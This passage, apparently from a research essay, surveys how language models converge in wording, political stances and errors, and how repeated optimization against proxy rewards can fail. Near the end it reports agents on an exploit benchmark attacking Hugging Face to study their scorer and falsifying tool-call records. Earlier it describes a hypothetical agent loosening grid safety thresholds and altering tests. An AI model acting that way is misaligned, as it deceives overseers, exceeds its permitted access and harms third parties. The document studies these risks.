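Changing how a model samples its words has had limited success. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a method that ignores words far less likely than the most likely one, at a high temperature. It reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs in this test still scored above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p showed no advantage in its own developers' human evaluations, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

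Rewording the prompt works better, at least by some measures. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five versions that asked for originality, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling images. With the most effective versions, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a second language model, used as a classifier, could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which wasn't statistically significant. The share of responses the classifier couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The researchers didn't measure quality, so we don't know whether the new prompts made the responses worse for readers.

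Asking models for originality can also produce a new cliché. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, but 44% of the answers were durian.

Jain and colleagues make the request more specific by first identifying the type of task, then asking for several responses that differ in the way that matters for it, such as plot for a story or method for a math problem. They report that this increases variety only where it is wanted. They also argue that the supposed trade-off between variety and quality may come from measuring both the same way for every task. Generating the extra responses takes more computation.

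Using several models also reduces similarity. In Davey and colleagues' data, switching from one model to another lowered it from 0.857 to 0.750, about half the distance to the human figure of 0.657. Turning off reasoning had a similar effect in the census, raising average surprisal from 1.54 to 2.10 bits among 25 models that allow it. Parikh didn't test how much accuracy those models lost on harder tasks.

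Fortier and colleagues doubt that changes after pretraining will be enough, since the preferences are already in the base model. A comparison of two DeepSeek models suggests that later training can increase variety substantially. V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but V3.2 had further training and a new reinforcement learning recipe. Its surprisal was 3.23 bits, compared with 1.61 for V3-0324. The modified reward that Gai and colleagues tested on small models also increased variety, without reducing accuracy.

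Higher surprisal can also come from mistakes. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest score in the census, at 5.30 bits, and 32% of its answers were unique to it. Parikh checked 22 of these unique answers and found 15 valid. Most of the other seven didn't belong to the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

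## Shared opinions and shared mistakes

How similarly two models phrase their answers doesn't show whether they share political opinions or make the same mistakes. Most assistants lean the same way on political questionnaires, but models from different developers differ clearly on some issues. The evidence for shared mistakes is stronger, and shared mistakes matter more for training because a model that judges another can't correct an error they both make.

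### Survey questions and writing tasks

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues published an early systematic study of models' opinions, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans, then compared the probability each model assigned to each answer with the answers of the general public and of 60 demographic groups.

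Their similarity score accounts for the order of the answers. Suppose a question has four answers, ordered from "A great deal" to "Not at all", and everyone in a group chooses the first. A model that always chooses the second is one step away out of a possible three, so it scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that always chooses the last scores 0. The KL divergence would be infinite in both cases.

Models trained on human feedback were less like the public in their opinions than base models were. The base model davinci scored 0.77 for similarity to both liberal and very conservative Americans, while the feedback-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 for liberals and 0.66 for the very conservative. The scores were lower partly because text-davinci-003 put nearly all its probability on one answer where people are divided. For example, it put more than 99% on approving of Joe Biden.

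*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing tasks because people seldom ask an assistant to fill in a poll. It combined requests from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. Eight models from four developers wrote the texts, and another model classified each one on a five-point scale from entirely for to entirely against.

On more than 70% of the issues, each model took the same stance in at least half of its texts, although the prompts asked for no stance. The models' profiles were also very similar. Röttger and colleagues compared them using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1, and no pair of models averaged more than about 0.02. However, moderate differences look tiny on this scale. If one model supports a proposal in 50% of its texts and another in 67%, their divergence is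 only about 0.02.

The models differed most on Chinese politics, on which Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable or neutral than the others. On 17 of the 20 issues with data on American voters, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Some agreement is desirable, since 25 of the 212 issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies.

### Why the method changes the result

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared two kinds of forced choice, one of which was a Swiss questionnaire that helps voters find like-minded candidates. On the questionnaire, all 66 models tested fell in a narrow region to the left of the average member of parliament, and a model's country of origin didn't predict its position. Leading models from different families agreed with one another more than politicians from the same party did (92.3% compared with 88.6%).

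In the second test, eight leading models had to vote yes or no on 48 real referendum proposals, based on official summaries. Most models now agreed most with the centre parties, and they differed from one another much more than in the first test. xAI's Grok voted yes on three proposals and Mistral on eight, while the other six models voted yes on 45% to 65%. Grok and Mistral rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which suggests a bias towards the status quo. Barmettler suggests that models may endorse a principle in a questionnaire but reject a specific bill with trade-offs.

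Models' answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ strongly.

| Who the prompt says is asking | Questions on which models' answers were closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Nobody specified | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
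| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

In a follow-up on 30 of the most partisan questions, the models had to say which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the prompt didn't identify the asker, 75% of the time they chose the answer Democrats favour. A model's account of its own answers is weak evidence about what caused them, but some of the agreement between models on standard questionnaires may come from similar guesses about who gives such tests. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* reports the same kind of shift towards the user's declared politics in Brazil.

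### Where developers' models differ

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted the IssueBench method for the Swedish election of September 2026. Six models wrote Swedish texts about 107 policy proposals, and the researchers averaged each model's stance on a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for). Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles. OpenAI's model wrote neutral text on 77 of the 107 proposals.

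Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. It averaged +1.22 on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03.

The supposedly neutral prompts may have favoured support. One prompt was to write an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. Such wording could explain why no model mostly opposed any proposal, but it can't account for all of Grok's results. Grok opposed adding a third legal gender (−0.46, compared with +0.83 for the others) and strongly supported repealing the existing gender recognition law (+1.92, compared with +0.79). Bruinsma and colleagues had not yet finished checking the AI classifier against human coders.

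Models from different countries also differ on subjects those countries disagree about. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then rate how favourable each description was. The ratings varied with the language and the developer's region. American models also differed from one another on progressive values. Barmettler found no effect of country, but that questionnaire covered Swiss policy and was entirely in German.

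Other tests also show both agreement and difference among models. In the role-play scenarios of *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left, while Grok didn't lean significantly either way. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found opposing stances among nine models on several of 24 sensitive issues.

Models from different developers also differ in their moral judgements. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to 116 moral vignettes with those of a representative sample of Americans, and found that the weight given to values such as care, loyalty and authority varied by developer. Each developer's larger models were further from the human answers, but the shift could be the same across developers or differ between them.

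### Do newer versions agree more?

There is little evidence on whether opinions converge over generations. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of earlier and later models and found that six had moved one way and six the other. But even if each model had a 75% chance of moving in the same direction, a test with 12 pairs would detect the trend only about 39% of the time.

A new version's score may also change only because the model responds differently to cues about the asker. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Plasticity* that recent frontier models adapt reliably to political context in the prompt, while small and older models do so only weakly or erratically.

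A comparison of IssueBench with the Swedish study also can't show whether models drifted apart between 2024 and 2026, because IssueBench didn't include Grok and the two studies used different languages, issues and classifiers.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Mistakes are easier to compare than opinions because they can be checked against a correct answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

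| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Average rate of choosing the same wrong answer | 60% | 42% |
| Rate expected by chance | 33% | 13% |
| Increase if both models have the same developer | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Increase if both models' accuracy is one standard deviation above average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

Chance is lower on the Hugging Face leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options instead of four. The last two rows come from a regression that estimates each factor's effect with the others held constant. On HELM, high accuracy was associated with a much larger increase than having the same developer, so accurate models from different companies may still make the same mistakes.

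Some pairs of models made suspiciously similar mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Accurate models might share more errors simply because the questions they still miss have an especially tempting wrong option, or a mistake in the answer key. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined the role of difficulty and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Their measure also adjusts for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

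κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 14.7/34.7, or 0.42. The full version of κ uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, so it also counts differences in confidence.

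Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Comparing only models from different developers excludes distillation within a company, but models could still have learned from another company's outputs, and the study doesn't establish the cause.

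Shared mistakes limit what developers can gain by polling several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Weaker models can also lower a vote's accuracy, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

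### When the judge shares the student's mistakes

A judge with no answer key has to rely on its own knowledge. Suppose a student and a judge each get 20% of four-option questions wrong, and the judge accepts only answers that match its own. If their errors are independent, only 2% of the accepted answers are wrong, so filtering removes most of the student's mistakes.

Now suppose that the judge is wrong on 70% of the questions the student misses, and that when it is wrong on these, it chooses the student's wrong answer 60% of the time. About 10% of the accepted answers would then be wrong. Filtering again with the same judge would remove none of them, because they all match the judge's own answers.

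Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers in place of the answer key. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answers were wrong. In training, a student that surpassed such a judge would lose reward for some of its improvements.

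In preference leakage, a judge favors its own students, but judges also favor other models that make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from other models as right or wrong. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51%. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose errors were more like its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

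A student model may also learn less from the labels of a model similar to it. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones fine-tuned for the task, using 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. The students gained 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 11.2 when they trained on the correct answers. They gained more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes. This relationship weakened after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between the models, and it doesn't prove that similarity caused the smaller gains.

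In iterated RLHF, new labels correct the policy less effectively if a model that shares the policy's mistakes replaces the human raters. Human raters also make persistent errors, but a person may still catch a mistake that most models make.

Shared mistakes are less of a problem where checking an answer is easier than producing one, since a judge may then detect an error it would have made itself. Running code or consulting a reliable source also helps. Developers who use model judges could ask people to check a sample of the answers on which student and judge agree, because reviewing only the disagreements would never reveal a shared mistake.

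### Effects on users' opinions

Human feedback is also less independent if models influence the people who give it. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people replied to a social media post in a simulated discussion. Some saw suggested text from a model set up to argue that social media is good for society, and others from one set up to argue that it is bad. Bruinsma and colleagues cite this experiment and a later one as evidence that biased suggestions can shift users' attitudes, sometimes without the users noticing.

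The researchers chose the assistant's opinion in advance, so the experiment tests what a deliberately one-sided assistant can do. Ordinary assistants may have a different effect. If they adapt to a user's stated politics, as they did in Törnberg and Schimmel's study, they could strengthen the opinions people already hold instead of drawing everyone towards the same view.

If a model shifted people's opinions and the shift lasted until they rated models' answers, their ratings would pass some of the model's opinions on to its successor. Researchers could test whether such shifts last by randomly assigning people to different assistants and measuring their opinions before use, immediately afterwards and again some weeks later.

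## When accumulated optimization makes a proxy fail

Shared mistakes and shifted opinions both leave errors in the rewards that later models train on. The argument that such errors could become dangerous over many rounds has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training optimizes proxies that differ in places from what people want.
2. The effects of successive rounds and generations compound.
3. No step ties the final model to human-written text.
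4. Therefore the total optimization can become strong enough for the proxies to fail badly, even if no single round comes close.

Few people dispute the first premise. The second holds exactly in the idealized case and roughly in some experiments. The third holds for recipes that reset the reference model or drop the KL term, although pretraining on new human text still pulls each generation back toward that text.

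Even if all three are true, the conclusion also depends on what kind of errors the proxy makes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes a flawed reward as

r = w·q + (1 − w)·s

where q is how acceptable people would really find a response, s is a spurious feature such as an impressive tone, and w is the weight on acceptability. Exponential tilting then favours the spurious feature along with the real one.

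Suppose w is 0.6 and a prompt has two equally likely answers, one plain and one impressive. People would accept the plain answer 70% of the time and the impressive one 50% of the time, but the plain answer scores 0.2 for tone and the impressive one 0.9. The plain answer's reward is therefore 0.50 and the impressive one's is 0.66, so training favours the worse answer. With β = 1 and a reset after each round, average acceptance falls from 60% to 59.2% after one round, 53.4% after ten and 50.2% after thirty. Accumulation turns a negligible loss into a noticeable one, but acceptance can't fall below the impressive answer's 50%. The outcome could be disastrous only if a disastrous answer were available and scored well.

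### Is real training too weak?

In a comment on Buck Shlegeris's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022), the commenter davidad argued that raters prefer an invented answer that looks well reasoned to "I don't know". In human writing, text that looks well reasoned also tends to be coherent and consistent with other sources, and a model trained on that writing keeps some of this correlation. According to davidad, reinforcement learning breaks the correlation by optimizing for the appearance of good reasoning, while filtering a model's finished outputs preserves it.

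Shlegeris replied that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty ends at an exponentially tilted version of the original model, which doesn't generally suffer more from this problem than best-of-n does. Erik Jenner suspected that filtering only seemed safer because "people basically never filter strongly enough" to satisfy raters as well as a fine-tuned model would, and that filtering that strongly would probably take too much compute. Jenner thought enough selection could quite plausibly cause serious failures, but developers might not need to select that hard.

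Repeated training undermines the argument that cost limits selection. In the ideal case, Llama 3's six rounds of selection would equal best-of-1,000,000, which no developer could afford to run for every response in a single step. Developers may not need that much selection, but they tend to keep training while their measurements improve, and those measurements are also proxies.

Lambert regards even a single run as powerful. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, he calls reinforcement learning "a very strong optimizer" that extracts all the reward its environment offers.

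Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study what happens when total optimization pressure is very high. Their theory covers objectives that reward outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. In one example, a coding agent runs software for an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would be harmless because it couldn't get its changes accepted.

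Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about people's preferences that a safe proxy must contain:

information ≥ (1/p) · [ v·log₂(v/b) + (1 − v)·log₂( (1 − v)/(1 − b) ) ]

Here v is the lowest acceptable average value, b is roughly the value to expect from optimizing a reward unrelated to people's preferences, and p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. If v is 0.5, b is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two responses supplies at most one bit, so reaching that minimum would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be far larger, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes, because safe outcomes are very rare and most specific outcomes are unattainable. The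 danger therefore depends on quantities nobody has measured. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of others, though a second version allows for groups of similar outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization pressure can be useful. They maximize λ times the reward, minus the KL divergence from a starting policy, so their λ is 1/β in the notation used here. They show that for any limit on how much information a proxy may contain, there is a proxy within that limit and a positive λ that improve on the starting policy. They call this result Goldilocks' Law.

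Their argument concerns the total pressure, not the number of rounds that supply it. Under the rule for repeated tilting, k rounds with resets raise λ from 1/β to k/β, so a developer could choose a λ that is safe for one round and leave the safe range by repeating the round. However, the starting policy in their theory has no information about the world or people's preferences, whereas a language model has learned a great deal about both from human text. Someone who thinks real training is too weak to be dangerous could reasonably say that this prior knowledge makes the safe range much wider.

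### Rare, extreme errors

Whether further rounds do harm depends partly on how often the reward is very wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the sum of true value and an error, and study how extreme errors affect a KL-penalized policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a given level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises. Financial returns are a standard example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

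Many rounds with resets act like one round with a KL penalty that shrinks towards zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that, as the penalty shrinks, true value rises without limit if it has no upper bound and if the value and the error are independent and both light-tailed. In the earlier example with a shared, independent normal error, the gold reward rose as fast as the error, which fits this result.

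When errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can fail while barely diverging from the original. Suppose the original policy's probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1, so one response in a trillion scores over 10,000. A policy that produces such responses one time in a thousand raises its average reward by about 15, yet its KL divergence from the original is only 0.02 nats. A policy that produces responses scoring over a million one time in 100,000 achieves the same gain with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If those extreme scores are errors, true value hardly changes. If rewards were normally distributed with variance 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats could raise the average by only 0.2.

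When a proxy's error is heavy-tailed, a policy can score very high on the proxy while gaining almost no true value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. It can happen even if the error depends on true value, and even in a single round of training with a strict KL limit. Training may not find such a policy, though, because other policies also score well.

Accumulation matters more when errors are light-tailed but related to true value. Suppose true value is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward is exact for unusually good or bad responses, but for ordinary ones (those with a value between −1 and 1) it has a normal error with variance 4. The reward is right on average at every level of value, but nearly all the very highest scores come from ordinary responses with lucky errors, so strong selection favours those. Kwa and colleagues use this example to show that an unbiased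 reward isn't enough to prevent this. They say that average true value returns to 0 under ever stronger selection, but it approaches 1, because better responses within the ordinary range still have an advantage. Either way, true value stops rising while the reward continues to climb.

Accumulated optimization can also make a bounded reward fail. A grader that gives scores between 0 and 1 can't make heavy-tailed errors, so catastrophic Goodhart can't occur. But the one-in-a-million exploit described earlier had a bounded reward, and repeated resets still let it become the dominant behavior.

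### What the reward models looked like

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

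Sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so the paper also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one it found was extremely unlikely under the Llama model. A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Simply selecting high-scoring responses would gain far more reward for the same divergence.

This is encouraging, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Light-tailed rewards also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on true value, which could explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold rewards fall even though reward models seem light-tailed. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked so far.

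Future rewards may have heavier tails. For example, an agent that trades shares might earn reward in proportion to profit, and capping that reward would teach it to ignore very large losses. In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post about the same result, the author worries most about future reinforcement learning methods that optimize better and use rewards people can't inspect for outliers.

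### A stricter penalty

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily:

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ_y π(y|x) · [ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ]^(α−1)

The order α of the Rényi divergence sets how heavily it weights large probability ratios. As α approaches 1, it becomes the KL divergence. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, so limiting the divergence caps every ratio. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats has a Rényi divergence of 13.8 nats at order 2.

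Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi limit also limits the gain in average proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. That class excludes the 1/t³ example, but at order 2 a simpler bound covers any reward with a finite standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ · √( exp(D₂) − 1 )

At 1 nat, the gain is at most 1.3 standard deviations. Both results limit how far the proxy reward can rise, but neither rules out a fall in true value.

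The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a small reward model and used a stronger reward model to supply the gold reward. They made the training reward heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. With a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy diverged, whereas with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it generally rose and levelled off.

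They then trained a policy to find token sequences that fool a reward model directly. With a KL penalty, the second reward model's score again rose and then fell, while with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4 it tracked the training reward. But a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the same coefficient gives a stronger penalty, and some of the improvement may come from optimizing less. They also did not have people rate the outputs.

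The guarantee also holds only if the reference stays the same across rounds. The original model makes the threat discussed earlier in one response out of a million. The table gives the highest probability the threat can reach if every round allows 1 nat and then resets the reference.

| Rounds | KL limit | Rényi limit, order 2 | Ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.13% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 68% | 4.9% | 0.0007% |
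| 3 | 100% | 33% | 0.002% |
| 4 | 100% | 95% | 0.005% |

An order-2 limit is much safer for one round, but it delays the failure by only about two rounds if the reference keeps moving.

### What could stop the build-up

Developers usually change reward models, graders and tasks over time, so errors that differ between rounds partly cancel. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues applies only to a fixed objective. As a possible remedy, they suggest learning people's preferences while the system operates. They accept that designers can usually correct a particular failure after finding it, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

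New human comparisons can reveal some of those failures, as simulated comparisons did for Wolf and colleagues, but they can't reveal mistakes the raters still make. Model judges often make the same mistakes as the policy. Restarting from a base model doesn't undo the effect of selection on the training data.

An error could survive all of these correctives if every source of feedback shared it. Davidad's example is a plausible candidate, since human raters, reward models trained on their choices, and examples written by earlier assistants could all favour confident inventions. A program that checks facts against a reliable source would reduce that error, but only for questions it can check.

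### Choosing which models to release

Developers also discard models with failures they can see, so a visibly sycophantic or incoherent model isn't used to train later ones. But when tests don't detect certain faults, choosing the model that looks best can select for those faults.

Suppose one candidate version in ten has a hidden fault that raises its benchmark score by one standard deviation. If a developer releases the highest scorer of eight candidates, the released model has about a 27% chance of having the fault, compared with 10% for a random candidate. If that model then writes training data or judges responses for the next generation, the fault may become more common among that generation's candidates. A separate test that caught most faulty versions before the final choice would reverse much of this effect.

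Benchmarks and sales are both proxies of this kind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that tests intended to last for years now become too easy within months. In March 2026, the best models from four companies were within 25 points of one another on the Arena leaderboard, where people choose the better of two models' answers. A 25-point lead means winning about 53.6% of votes, so small differences in what voters like can decide which model comes first.

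The report adds that competition is shifting towards cost, reliability and performance in particular fields. These can be better proxies than votes, because a customer may notice when code stops working. But sales depend on what buyers notice and care about, so they give developers little reason to correct harm to other people or harm that appears years later.

### Evidence from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents pursued a proxy with great persistence. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into software and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents seemed to have attacked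 mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Early reports had said they wanted to steal the answers.

The agents had already worked out how to generate valid flags without breaking into anything. They didn't just submit them, because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, but agents still developed ways to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified tool calls. These were small tests, and the reasoning METR saw was always about fooling the scorer rather than people.

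This is strong evidence that capable agents can put a score ahead of the task it is supposed to measure, but it doesn't isolate the effect of accumulated optimization. A single long reinforcement learning run might produce the same focus on scorers. Many of the agents also had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark, so they could score only by cheating. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to investigate how the motives behind such incidents develop in training and deployment.

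OpenAI could test for accumulation by giving the same impossible tasks to snapshots from successive training rounds and to earlier model generations. It would also need a comparison model of similar ability with fewer rounds of training. If focus on the scorer increased with the number of rounds but not with ability, accumulation would be a more likely cause.

A different problem arises when Claude helps build its successors. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so more of a predecessor's choices could reach the next model without close inspection. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic described three possible futures in June 2026. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI makes companies far more productive while people keep control of the direction. Anthropic sees itself on this path. In the third,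 AI systems improve themselves without that control.

The share of work a model does doesn't measure how much optimization its successor inherits. Claude could write all the code for a training run while people choose the rewards and data. It could also write very little code but still judge which responses the next model learns from. To estimate the accumulated optimization, Anthropic would need records of which models wrote the data, set the rewards and judged the responses for each generation.
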